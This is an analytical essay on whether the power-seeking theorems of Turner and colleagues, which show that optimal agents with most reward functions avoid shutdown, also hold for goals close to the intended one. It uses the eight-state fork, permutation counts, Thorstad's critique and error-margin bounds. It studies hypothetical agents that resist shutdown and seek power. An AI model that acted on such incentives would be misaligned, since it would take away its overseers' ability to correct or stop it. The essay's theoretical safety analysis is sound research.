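# Whether power-seeking incentives hold for goals close to the intended objective

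## The power-seeking theorems and the objection that goals are not random

Agents with very different goals often have reason to do the same things along the way. Money helps with most plans, and so does staying alive. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence, and they worry that a capable machine with almost any goal would do better by avoiding its off switch and keeping its options open. In 2021, researchers turned part of this idea into theorems showing that, under certain conditions, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to avoid shutdown. But designers do not choose goals at random, and the theorems leave open whether a goal that narrowly misses the intended one would also have this effect.

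Suppose a firm wants a robot that cleans an office until someone tells it to stop, and then switches itself off. The engineers write an objective that matches this wish almost everywhere but rewards clean floors slightly too much, so cleaning after the instruction to stop earns more reward than the firm intended. The robot will still switch off if the objective rewards that strongly enough, but it will keep cleaning if the intended rewards for the two options were nearly equal. The engineers cannot work out which of these robots they have built from the fact that most conceivable objectives favour continuing to clean.

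### States, rewards and horizons

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of choice over time. An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. The intended reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want. A near-miss goal is a reward function that differs from the intended reward by a small error, where "small" can be defined in several ways.

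A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, we use a discount factor, gamma, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for gamma to the power t of its value. One unit of reward at every step forever then has a discounted total of 1/(1 − gamma), which is 10 when gamma is 0.9 and 100 when gamma is 0.99. An optimal policy collects the largest discounted total that the environment allows.

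As gamma approaches 1, the horizon becomes very long and the natural measure is average reward per step. Only the state or loop where the agent ends up affects this average. For example, an agent that passes once through a state worth 50 and then stays forever in a state worth 1 has a long-run average of 1.

### The fork

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds its argument around an example with eight states. From the starting state, the agent must go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. The left and right rooms each have an entrance and two further states. In the left room, the agent can stay in L1 but not in L2, so the most it can do with L2 is alternate between it and L1. In the right room, the agent can stay in either R1 or R2. Neither room has a way back to the start.

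The right room plainly offers more than the left, and both offer more than shutdown. To make this exact, Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Take a state s, work out the best total the agent could collect from there under one reward function, and average the result over many reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − gamma) / gamma) × average of [optimal value at s − reward of s itself]

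The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps power finite as gamma approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. R2 has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws, because from there the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. L1 lies in between, at 7/12 when gamma is close to 1.

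These figures depend on the choice of reward functions to average over. If all the weight is on a reward function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. So a claim that agents "tend" to avoid shutdown needs a way of comparing goals that does not assume the conclusion.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues use permutations of a reward function, which assign the same numbers to different states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the theorems, Thorstad (2026) gives the states in the fork these rewards: 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of L1 and L2, 1 for each of R1 and R2, and 0 for the start and the two entrances. An agent with a long horizon and these rewards shuts itself down, because 3 per step is more than it can get in either room. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and R2 makes the same agent go right, because it can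 now get 3 per step in the right room and only 1 from shutdown. Swapping shutdown's 3 with one of the 2s in the left room instead makes it go left.

Any reward function that makes shutdown strictly best gives it a higher reward than R2. After the swap, R2 has the higher reward, so shutdown is no longer best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each shutdown-favouring function has its own shutdown-avoiding partner. Shutdown-favouring functions therefore cannot outnumber shutdown-avoiding ones.

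The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. Thorstad's eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Under average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them (19%), some way of staying on is strictly best in 1,210 (72%), and the remaining 149 are ties.

"Most" in the theorems refers to a count of this kind. For every reward function, the following must hold:

number of permutations under which staying on is strictly better ≥ number of permutations under which shutdown is strictly better

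The inequality is weaker than it sounds because it permits an even split and ignores ties. Turner and Tadepalli later proved lower bounds on how lopsided the count must be. But the inequality holds inside every orbit separately, whatever reward values one starts with, so objecting to a particular probability distribution over rewards does not undermine it.

The count gives every arrangement in an orbit the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that designers might be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. The inequality also holds when everyone knows the reward function in full, but then it does not help predict behaviour. The agent with a reward of 3 for shutdown shuts down, whatever agents with the other 1,679 arrangements would do.

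### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues proved two main groups of results, one of which holds at every discount factor. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of a given reward function, provided that the agent has no other route into either region. The copy has to be exact, and few realistic environments meet that condition.

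The other group of theorems concerns average reward and has much weaker conditions, since only the final states and loops have to match up. One corollary is that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given resting state, as long as there are others. A shutdown state with no exit is a resting state, so such policies tend to avoid it. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player's character dies now, the game ends on one particular screen, but if it survives, it can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions over the possible endings therefore make it optimal to survive, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

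That illustration depends on how one defines the states. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner what happens if every game ends on the same "game over" screen, with no score. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then have no general tendency to stay alive. Filan said this made such far-sighted agents seem a poor model of smart ones. Turner agreed and suggested that a discount factor slightly below 1 would suit that case better.

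Thorstad extends this point by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. One can accept this, in which case adding idle states to the off switch would solve the problem. Or one can reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so their number doesn't matter. The second reply seems right to me as a description of real goals, but it removes the reason for thinking that a single shutdown state is at a disadvantage.

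The theorems also make more familiar assumptions: the environment is finite, the agent sees all of it, its policy is exactly optimal, and rewards attach to states. Turner told Filan that if goals instead range over entire histories of actions and observations, the tendency vanishes in deterministic environments, and just as many goals favour going left as going right. Even under the paper's assumptions, an action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment in the paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative to a state with 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of uniformly random reward functions. In the interview, Turner gave the example of a teleporter that reaches everywhere on Earth except one spot. An upgrade would add that spot, but most travellers have no use for it.

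Finally, power in these results means being well placed to reach one's own goals, which need not come at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies with long horizons would gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

### The random-goals objection

The random-goals objection is that a count treating all rearrangements of a goal alike may not apply to the few goals that AI development produces. People who build AI systems choose objectives with care, and training pushes the system towards what they want.

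Thorstad illustrates the objection with an everyday case. A passer-by can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make the passer-by a robber, but nobody would conclude that the passer-by is honest by luck. If blackmail and murder are added as options, valued at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values make some crime the best option, but the passer-by is no more dangerous than before. Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that its upbringing or training did not shuffle them at random.

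This seems decisive against the claim that shutdown-avoidance is likely because it is common in the orbit, but it is weaker against near-miss goals. The old lady is safe partly because the gap between 1 and −100 is too large for a modest error in the passer-by's values to close. If the two outcomes were valued at 1 and 0.9, a good upbringing with a slight flaw might well produce a robber. Thorstad also relies on the premise that a capable system with imperfect training would still reliably learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. The fork involves no learning, so it can neither support nor refute that premise.

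Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their discussion they granted that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but replied that it may still be hard to specify orbit members that do not reward bad power-seeking. In the interview Turner put this more strongly and spoke of a "very narrow target".

However, a rare target is not necessarily hard to hit. Only one ten-digit telephone number in ten billion reaches a given friend, yet people dial it correctly every day. The caller's worry should be that a single wrong digit reaches a stranger. The reply likewise needs a claim about the effect of small errors, and a count over an orbit cannot supply one because an orbit does not define a distance between goals. Swapping shutdown's 3 with R2's 1 is a large change to the goal, but the count treats it like any other change.

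Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the remark about difficulty and refers instead to a generalised theorem for the case where only some reward functions are plausible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results in this way to any retargetable decision procedure, meaning one whose choice can switch when its goal is permuted. The generalised theorem requires the set of plausible goals to contain the permuted goals too, and a set of goals close to the intended objective may well not contain them.

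### What is special about the intended reward?

Filan told Turner that some reward function would presumably produce the behaviour people want. He asked what makes that function an exception, given that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner answered, without naming a special property, that power-seeking is not bad in itself and that an agent could seek power responsibly. But he said that if we learn an agent is seeking power, most of the possible explanations end in catastrophe, because relatively few goals would lead it to use that power for people's benefit. Filan concluded that what he really wanted might involve seeking power in a way that would be fine for him, and Turner replied that this "could be true".

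This answer drops the assumption that a good goal must be one that favors accepting shutdown. It also relies on counting goals to infer that a power-seeking agent is probably harmful, so the objection that goals are not random applies again. To draw conclusions about goals close to the intended one, we have to ask what the intended reward recommends at the choice in question. There are three possibilities, and the fork can represent each.

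The intended reward disfavours power because shutdown gives 3 per step and the best room gives 2, as in Thorstad's example. A near-miss goal makes staying on optimal only if its errors offset this whole margin of 1 per step, so the outcome depends on the size of the margin and where the errors fall.

**The intended reward is indifferent.** Shutdown, L1, L2, R1 and R2 all have a reward of 2, so even a tiny error determines which option is optimal. If each of the five states receives an independent error from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is optimal between a fifth and a quarter of the time. This happens when its error is the largest of the five, and sometimes when only L2's is larger, since the agent can visit L2 only every other step. The counting argument regains much of its strength here, because the intended reward leaves the choice open and the errors are roughly random.

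**The intended reward favours power.** Shutdown gives a reward of 1 and the best room gives 2, so the designers want the agent to stay on. Turner's dissertation gives the example of a robotic cartographer that ought to prevent its own deactivation. A small error in the reward will usually not change the choice to stay on. The risk lies in how an agent with a slightly wrong goal later uses the options it has kept.

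The same reward function can be classified differently from one choice to another. For example, a delivery robot's owners may want it to resist a thief who reaches for its off switch but let an engineer turn it off.

### Turner's later verdict

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that had introduced the results on the forum LessWrong, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote of having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving the theorems.

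The reason was that Turner had changed his mind about reward. The theorems describe policies that collect as much reward as possible. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens some behaviours over others, and a system trained this way need not end up pursuing reward. The fact that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown therefore implies little about what a system trained on one of them will do. Turner was less critical of his work with Tadepalli, which had moved away from optimal policies.

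Researchers still cite the theorems despite this objection. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, treats the 2021 result as the central one about optimal policies, but stresses that it covers most reward functions rather than all, and repeats Turner's caution about trained systems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used a more abstract model and concluded that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth in it but may be of little use for prediction, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring.

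Turner's criticism applies to the step from a training reward to the behaviour of a trained system. It does not affect which actions are optimal for an agent that ranks outcomes by some goal and plans well, however it acquired that goal. The question therefore remains whether such an agent has an incentive to seek power when its goal is close to the intended one. The criticism also implies that designers can write down exactly the reward they intended and still get a system whose goal is slightly different from the one they wanted.

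## What counts as a goal close to the intended one

An agent can miss the intended goal slightly in several different senses, and the power-seeking results carry over to some of them and not to others. Take Thorstad's rewards for the fork as the intended ones: 3 for shutdown, 2 for L1 and L2, 1 for R1 and R2, and 0 elsewhere. A goal could be close to it in any of these ways:

- Small error in every state's reward. The goal gives shutdown 2.9 instead of 3, say, and no other state is off by more than 0.1.
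- Permutation. The goal uses the same eight numbers but puts them on different states, for instance 3 on R2 and 1 on shutdown.
- Slightly longer description. A program that computes the goal needs only a few more symbols than one that computes the intended reward.
- Agreement on observed features. The goal rewards whatever the designers measure, such as clean floors, just as the intended reward does, and may differ on everything else.
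- Agreement in training. The agent does in training what the intended reward recommends, whatever it would do elsewhere.

A goal can be close to the intended one by one measure and far from it by another. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and R2 takes only a short extra instruction, so the two goals have similar descriptions. But the swap changes the reward of each state by 2, which is large when the intended rewards range only from 0 to 3.

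### Errors state by state

The plainest measure is the largest error in any single state. A goal R is within epsilon of the intended reward R* if, for every state s,

|R(s) − R*(s)| ≤ epsilon

This number means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function and its exact opposite can be brought as close together as we like by shrinking both. If we multiply Thorstad's rewards by 0.01, shutdown gives 0.03 per step and the best room 0.02, so an error of 0.1 that was harmless before can now reverse the choice. Adding 5 to every state's reward creates an error of 5 everywhere but changes no decision.

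STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes these effects. It first replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only in ways that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One such difference is a bonus for entering a state that the agent loses again, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. STARC then divides each representative by its size, so that scale has no effect, and takes an ordinary distance between the results. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

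This distance, d, limits regret, which is the amount of intended reward that an agent gives up by following the wrong goal. Write J for the total that a policy collects under the intended reward. If the near-miss goal ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then

J(A) − J(B) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × d

where U depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form. Together the bounds make a small distance both necessary and sufficient for low regret, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result. An older distance called EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), has a regret bound too, but one that scales with the overall size of the reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved that it fails once one measures regret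 against the gap between the best and worst policies. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC.

An agent can refuse to shut down and still have low regret. In the fork, with a long horizon, the best policy gets a reward of 3 per step and the worst gets 1. Refusing shutdown loses at least 1 out of a range of 2, so a goal that causes it cannot be very close. If the right room also contains a disaster, a state with a reward of −997 where the agent could stay forever, the range grows to 1,000, and refusing shutdown may lose only a thousandth of it. A goal with that little regret counts as very close and could still keep the agent running. It could not make the agent settle in the disaster, though, so the bound limits how much harm the refusal does by the designers' own standard.

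### An orbit is not a neighbourhood

Swapping the rewards of two states changes each reward by the difference between them. If the rewards were 3 and 1, each is now wrong by 2, and if they were 3 and −997, each is wrong by 1,000. A swap is a small change only when the two rewards are nearly equal.

The orbit also leaves out almost every goal close to the intended reward. For example, it excludes a goal that gives shutdown 2.9 and matches the intended reward elsewhere, because 2.9 is not one of the eight numbers. Thorstad's numbers are all whole, so any rearrangement that changes the intended reward changes it by at least 1 in some state. The intended reward is therefore the only member of the orbit that stays within 0.9 of the intended reward in every state.

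If we loosen the tolerance to 1 and repeat the count from the fork, 63 of the 1,680 arrangements differ from the intended reward by at most 1 in every state. Shutdown is strictly best in 27 of these and some way of staying on in 28, with 8 ties. Over the whole orbit the figures were 321, 1,210 and 149, so leaving out the remote arrangements reduces a majority of nearly four to one to about even. The 28 nearby cases where staying on is best are not subtle errors, since in all of them shutdown has dropped to 2 and a state in the left room has risen to 3.

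Turner at first drew a different lesson from orbits. He wrote that the theorems rule out particularly safe orbits, in which designers could permute the rewards slightly by mistake without harm. He thought the work was beginning to explain why slightly misspecified rewards would probably encourage misaligned power-seeking, though he has since withdrawn his endorsement of that discussion. He compared this to Minesweeper, in which the player must avoid tiles that hide mines. In this analogy, the theorems guarantee that for every tile, there is a mine under that tile or its mirror image across the diagonal.

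The board picture is useful, but it also shows that the guarantee may not cover goals near the intended one. Suppose one side of the board measures the reward of shutdown and the other the reward of R2. Swapping the two rewards reflects a tile across the diagonal, where they are equal, so (3, 1) goes to (1, 3). A player who aims at (3, 1) and misses slightly lands on a neighbouring tile, and the guarantee about (1, 3) does not cover that tile. The mirror image is a neighbour only for tiles beside the diagonal.

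### The closure condition

In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, some permutations of a retargetable procedure's goal switch its choice from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. In their Pac-Man example, A is dying to a ghost and B contains two pieces of fruit. Suppose the goal gives 10 to dying, 5 to one fruit and 0 to the other. Swapping the 10 with either fruit's value makes the player survive. Of the six possible arrangements of these values, which form the goal's orbit, dying is best in two and a fruit is best in four.

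The general version starts from a set of goals that one regards as plausible, which Turner and Tadepalli write as Θ. A procedure is retargetable n times over if, for the goals in each orbit, we can find n permutations that meet these conditions whenever a goal in Θ leads to A:

1. Every one of the n permuted goals leads to B.
2. Every one of the n permuted goals also belongs to Θ.
3. No two of the permutations ever produce the same goal, even when they start from different ones.

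So goals that lead to B outnumber goals that lead to A by at least n to 1 among the plausible members of any orbit. The proof matches each goal that leads to A with n goals of its own that lead to B. The theorem covers, for example, a simple learner that tries out actions and then repeats the best one.

The second condition, closure, determines whether the theorem applies to near-miss goals. Let Θ be the set of all goals within epsilon of the intended reward R*, and consider swapping the rewards of states a and b. If R*(a) = R*(b), the swap keeps every goal inside Θ, because both states allow the same range of rewards. If R*(a) exceeds R*(b) by D, consider the goal that equals R* everywhere except at a, where it is epsilon higher. After the swap, the reward at b is R*(a) + epsilon, and its error is D + epsilon, which exceeds the tolerance however large epsilon is. Therefore, a swap maps Θ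 onto itself only if R* is equal at the two states.

The theorem needs slightly less than this, since it applies the swap only to goals that lead to shutdown. That matters, because it makes the outcome depend on what the designers want:

- If the intended reward ranks shutdown above every other state, the condition fails. In Thorstad's example with a tolerance of 0.1, every near-miss goal gives shutdown about 3 and R2 about 1, and a swap produces errors of about 2. Other permutations do no better. A goal that gives shutdown 3.1 can only be retargeted by moving the 3.1 to a state that ought to have 2 or less.
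- If the intended reward is indifferent, with 2 for shutdown and for every state in the two rooms, the condition holds. We can swap shutdown with L1, R1 or R2, so near-miss goals that favour staying on outnumber the others by at least three to one.
- If the intended reward gives R2 more than shutdown, the condition holds again. Suppose the rewards should be 1 for shutdown and 2 for R2, and a near-miss goal with a tolerance of 0.6 gives them 1.6 and 1.5. Swapping these gives 1.5 and 1.6, which is closer to what the designers intended.

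The local version of the theorem therefore applies where the designers want the agent to stay on or have no preference. The theorem gives no result about small errors where they want the agent to shut down, which is the case that causes most worry. Small errors may still be unsafe there, and working out their effect requires knowing the sizes of the rewards.

Turner has argued that people's ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the closure condition to hold in the appropriate situations. That is plausible for the set of all objectives someone might write down, but the argument doesn't help with the much smaller set they might write down while trying to express one particular wish.

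### Thorstad's argument from permutations

Thorstad calls permutations "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on its values, not on rearrangements of them. But Thorstad accepts that Turner and colleagues were presumably thinking about other agents that might easily have existed, and reconstructs their reasoning as follows. With a slightly different design or training environment, an agent that seeks shutdown could easily have had the same values in a different order, and most orders make an agent avoid shutdown. So the agent seeks shutdown by luck, and anyone who trains many agents like it should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

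Thorstad rejects the inference that a slightly different goal would rank options in another order. For example, a passer-by who would rather help an old lady than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, no matter how many other crimes they could commit.

Thorstad is right on the main point, and the counts above support it more strongly than the old lady example. Slight changes in design may well produce slight changes in reward, but those are not permutations. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, Thorstad's complaint is that the rearranged goals do not belong in Θ. Turner and Tadepalli left that question open, so their theorem is compatible with his complaint.

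Two other parts of the argument are less secure, and one is the match between the numbers and the story. Thorstad says it is particularly doubtful that the agent was lucky if the outcomes other than shutdown involve grievous harm to humanity. But the example gives those outcomes rewards of 2 and 1, against 3 for shutdown, so the agent finds them only a little worse. The reward for a grievous harm should be something like −100. An agent with rewards of 3 and 2 lacks the wide gap that protects the old lady.

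The other is the claim about the number of crimes, which depends on how errors arise. Suppose that a flawed upbringing has a 1% chance of making any given crime more attractive than helping. If the flaws affect each crime independently, the chance that at least one crime is more attractive than helping is about 3% with three crimes and about 50% with seventy. If upbringing instead instils a single aversion to hurting people, one flaw affects all the crimes together, and the chance stays near 1% however many there are. Thorstad's view fits the second case, which is probably the better description of people. For a machine that learned the value of each outcome separately, the number of bad options would matter, and this part of the counting argument would hold.

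### Goals that are a few bits longer

A rearranged goal looks closer to the intended one if we measure distance by length of description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a reward function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution that halves a function's weight for each extra bit. Turner proved a theorem against the hope that such a prior would favour harmless goals. That hope rests on the idea that only a contrived program would produce a power-seeking goal.

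It applies to environments that satisfy the symmetry conditions of the original results. Take all the computable reward functions that make some fixed action optimal that does not seek power, such as shutting down, and all those for which seeking power is strictly optimal. Then

weight of power-seeking functions ≥ 2^(−C) × weight of the others

where C is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe a suitable permutation. To prove this, start with any program for a reward function that favours shutdown. Add instructions that search through the permutations of the states, find one that meets the theorem's conditions, and apply it to the output. The longer program computes a power-seeking reward function, and different starting functions give different results. Each power-seeking variant is at most C bits longer than its original, so it has at least 2^(−C) of its weight, and adding up all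 the variants gives the inequality.

This is the best reply to Thorstad among the results on permutations, because it gives a sense in which every shutdown-seeking goal has a power-seeking neighbour. It also resembles one kind of real mistake, since a programmer can swap two states by mistyping one index in a table of rewards.

The bound is very loose. Even if C were only 15 bits, it would guarantee the power-seeking functions just 1/32,768 of the weight of the others. Turner expected the true share to be much larger, since the proof counts only one permutation and ignores every power-seeking function with a short program of its own. However, counting more permutations may raise the bound less than it seems. If N permutations would work, a program needs about log₂ N more bits to specify which one it uses. Each variant then has a weight of 2^(−C)/N, so all N together add up to 2^(−C) again.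 The total grows only if some permutations can be described in far fewer bits than it takes to give their position in a list.

Turner originally stated that C did not depend on the environment, then corrected this, because the program that searches for a permutation has to contain a description of the environment. In a complicated world C could run to thousands of bits, which would make the bound worthless. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. One can design a language in which any chosen reward function takes a single bit, and so give power-seeking functions nearly all of the prior weight or almost none.

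A more basic reason to doubt that closeness in description is the closeness we want is that it makes every goal close to its own reversal, since the instruction "now do the opposite" is short. It also doesn't distinguish direction, because the same short swap turns a goal that makes shutdown the best state into one that makes R2 the best, and back again. The measure is a reasonable guide for typing errors, though a robot with two rewards swapped would probably misbehave in its first test. Training can produce subtler errors, and nobody has shown that they resemble short edits to a program.

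Rohin Shah, who summarised Turner's result in the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised two similar caveats. The first can be illustrated by a customer choosing between a local shop that sells books and video games and a supermarket that sells food, plants, cleaning supplies and tools. For every customer who prefers the shop because of its books, there is another with the same preferences rearranged, who prefers the supermarket because of its food. But if we know that our customer likes books and cares little about food, the rearranged customer is irrelevant. Shah did not think we could rule out that our knowledge of human objectives is like this, but added that, given Turner's theorem, an appeal to simplicity would not be enough to establish it. The second caveat was that the argument depends on symmetries in the environment, and people still disagreed about whether good models of the world would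 have them.

### Rewards built from features

Designers rarely choose a separate number for each state. They reward things that they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in football. Turner conceded that most permutations of such an objective are implausible, because they give a high reward to one state and a low reward to another with no simple rule behind the difference. So he moved the permutations from the states to the weights of the features:

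R(s) = weight 1 × feature 1 of s + weight 2 × feature 2 of s + ...

Turner and Tadepalli applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward might be 5 points for each sword and 2 for each key the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a capable learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more points, and swapping the two point values makes it leave. A learner too weak to find its way out stays there whatever the point values are. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

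Basing rewards on features can strengthen the original result. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to two states or right to three. On the left, one state contains a triangle and the other is blank. On the right, one contains a circle, one contains a star, and one is blank. If every state can have its own reward, the right side has room for only one copy of the left side, and the theorem guarantees that going right is optimal for at least half of the permutations. If rewards depend only on the shapes, the triangle can be swapped with either the circle or the star, and the guaranteed share rises to two thirds. In general, n such swaps guarantee a share of n/(n + 1). For example, if the shapes have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the triangle has the highest weight in two of the six arrangements, and the agent goes right in the other four.

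Other features remove the effect. Suppose the reward is a × x + b × y, where (x, y) is the agent's position. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If a and b are both −1, the agent goes left and collects 2 per step. Exchanging a and b leaves the reward unchanged, so every member of this orbit goes left. No relabelling of the two coordinates turns the options on the left into those on the right, so the theorem does not apply. Cruder features can also weaken the effect. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are only two weights to exchange and the count is split evenly between survival and death, whereas a count over individual states might favour survival by a thousand to one.

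None of these shares is the probability that a near-miss goal seeks power. Two thirds of the arrangements of the weights 3, 2 and 1 favour going right, but a designer who wants the agent to reach the triangle and is off by 0.1 in each weight still gets an agent that goes left. The closure argument applies to weights as well as to states, so a small enough neighbourhood of the intended weights contains the swapped ones only if the intended weights are equal.

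When a reward is a weighted sum of features, two goals with nearly the same weights can disagree widely about extreme states, because the error in a weight is multiplied by the amount of the feature. A weight that is wrong by 0.01 changes the reward by 0.01 in a state with one unit of the feature and by 5 in a state with 500 units. Goals that agree on every observed feature can still differ by any amount, because the intended reward may also depend on something the designers do not measure. A goal that omits it is wrong by however much it adds to the reward.

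### Agreement in training

Designers can most easily check how an agent behaves in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which that behaviour is optimal, and these functions can differ greatly. Shah's newsletter describes an experiment in which Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had required the same moves in every training maze. Skalse and colleagues observed that testing a learned reward function on more examples has the same limitation. The test establishes accuracy only on the kind of data it includes, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that data.

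Here the closure condition can hold even if the designers want the agent to shut down. Suppose the agent could not reach the shutdown state or either room of the fork during training. Its training behaviour then does not constrain the rewards of those states, so exchanging the rewards of shutdown and R2 turns one training-compatible goal into another. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore applies to the whole set, and in every orbit within it at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutting down. This result only counts goals, and training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others. But unlike a set of goals with small errors in every state, this set contains rearranged goals.

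## How large an error must be to change the optimal choice

Suppose the designers want the agent to shut down, and let e be the largest error in any state's reward. Whether a small error changes the optimal choice depends on how e compares with the advantage that the intended reward gives to shutting down.

### The 2e bound

Take an agent with a very long horizon, which ranks policies by their average reward per step. That average is a weighted mean of the rewards of the states the policy visits, so if no single reward is off by more than e, the average can't be off by more than e either. Let A be the best policy under the intended reward and B the best policy under the near-miss goal. Then

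intended average of B ≥ near-miss average of B − e

≥ near-miss average of A − e

≥ intended average of A − 2e

The middle step holds because B is the best policy under the near-miss goal, and the other two steps use the limit on the averages. So an agent that perfectly optimises the wrong reward loses at most 2e of the intended reward per step.

The loss can reach 2e per step, so no smaller bound holds. Suppose shutdown should give a reward of 3 per step and some room 2.8, but the near-miss goal gives shutdown 0.1 too little and the room 0.1 too much, so both give 2.9. The agent is then indifferent and may well choose the room, which loses 0.2 per step, or 2e for an error of e = 0.1.

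For discounted totals, the simulation lemma gives the corresponding bound. If no reward is off by more than e, the total of any policy changes by at most e/(1 − gamma), and the policy that is optimal for the wrong rewards falls short of the true optimum by at most twice that, which is again worth 2e per step. For example, a shutdown state that gives 3 per step has a total of about 300 when gamma is 0.99, and with e at 0.1 the agent can lose up to 20 of that. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) cites it as a standard tool.

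The simulation lemma also covers mistakes about where actions lead, which can do much more damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and gamma is 0.99, so that no policy can collect more than 100. If every reward is off by 0.01, a policy's total is off by at most 1. If instead the agent assigns half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states at each step, Lobel and Parr's bound allows the total to be off by 33. In their worst case, a state gives a reward of 1 forever, but the agent believes that each step carries a small chance of falling into a state that gives nothing forever. A mistaken transition affects every later reward, whereas an error in a state's reward counts only while the agent is in that state, so the loss per step from a wrong reward does not grow with the horizon.

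### Margins

The margin is how much more reward per step the best policy earns under the intended goal than the best policy of the rival kind, such as shutting down rather than staying on. If every reward is wrong by at most e, each policy's reward per step changes by at most e, so the difference between two policies changes by at most 2e. Shutdown therefore remains optimal if its margin is above 2e. In Thorstad's version of the fork the margin is 1, so the agent will still shut down even if every reward is off by any amount less than 0.5.

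The rule covers the worst case, and many larger errors leave the optimal choice unchanged. In the fork, a long-horizon agent shuts down as long as the reward for shutdown is higher than the rewards for L1, R1 and R2 and the average of the rewards for L1 and L2. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses inequalities like these to find the exact region of rewards where a policy stays optimal, for any MDP. In the fork, the reward for shutdown can rise without limit, or the reward for L2 alone can rise from 2 to almost 4, without changing the optimal policy, but the rewards for shutdown and L1 can move towards each other by only 0.5 each before it changes.

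The same paper points out that the usual sensitivity analysis in optimisation software cannot find this boundary, because it changes one reward at a time. With the other rewards held fixed, shutdown's reward can fall by almost 1, or L1's can rise by almost 1, without changing the optimal choice. A designer who checked the rewards this way would conclude that errors just under 1 were safe, which is twice the true limit.

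Margins also explain Thorstad's observation that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but that this is no reason to expect a catastrophe. Suppose the designers value the disempowerment of humanity at −100 per step and shutdown at 0. A goal must then be off by at least 50 in some state to rank disempowerment above shutdown, and a bonus of 0.01 for tea is far smaller.

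Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent assigns far too little disvalue to some forms of disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Both involve a large error in the reward of at least one state. So under both Thorstad's account and the 2e rule, a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere is harmless when the margin is this wide. Neither shows whether the errors that training produces are small everywhere.

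*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the action gap in a state as the total value of the best action minus that of the next best. If errors shift the value of each action by at most some amount, the optimal action can change only in states where the gap is no more than twice that amount. When two actions tie for best, the gap is zero, so even a tiny error can change the choice.

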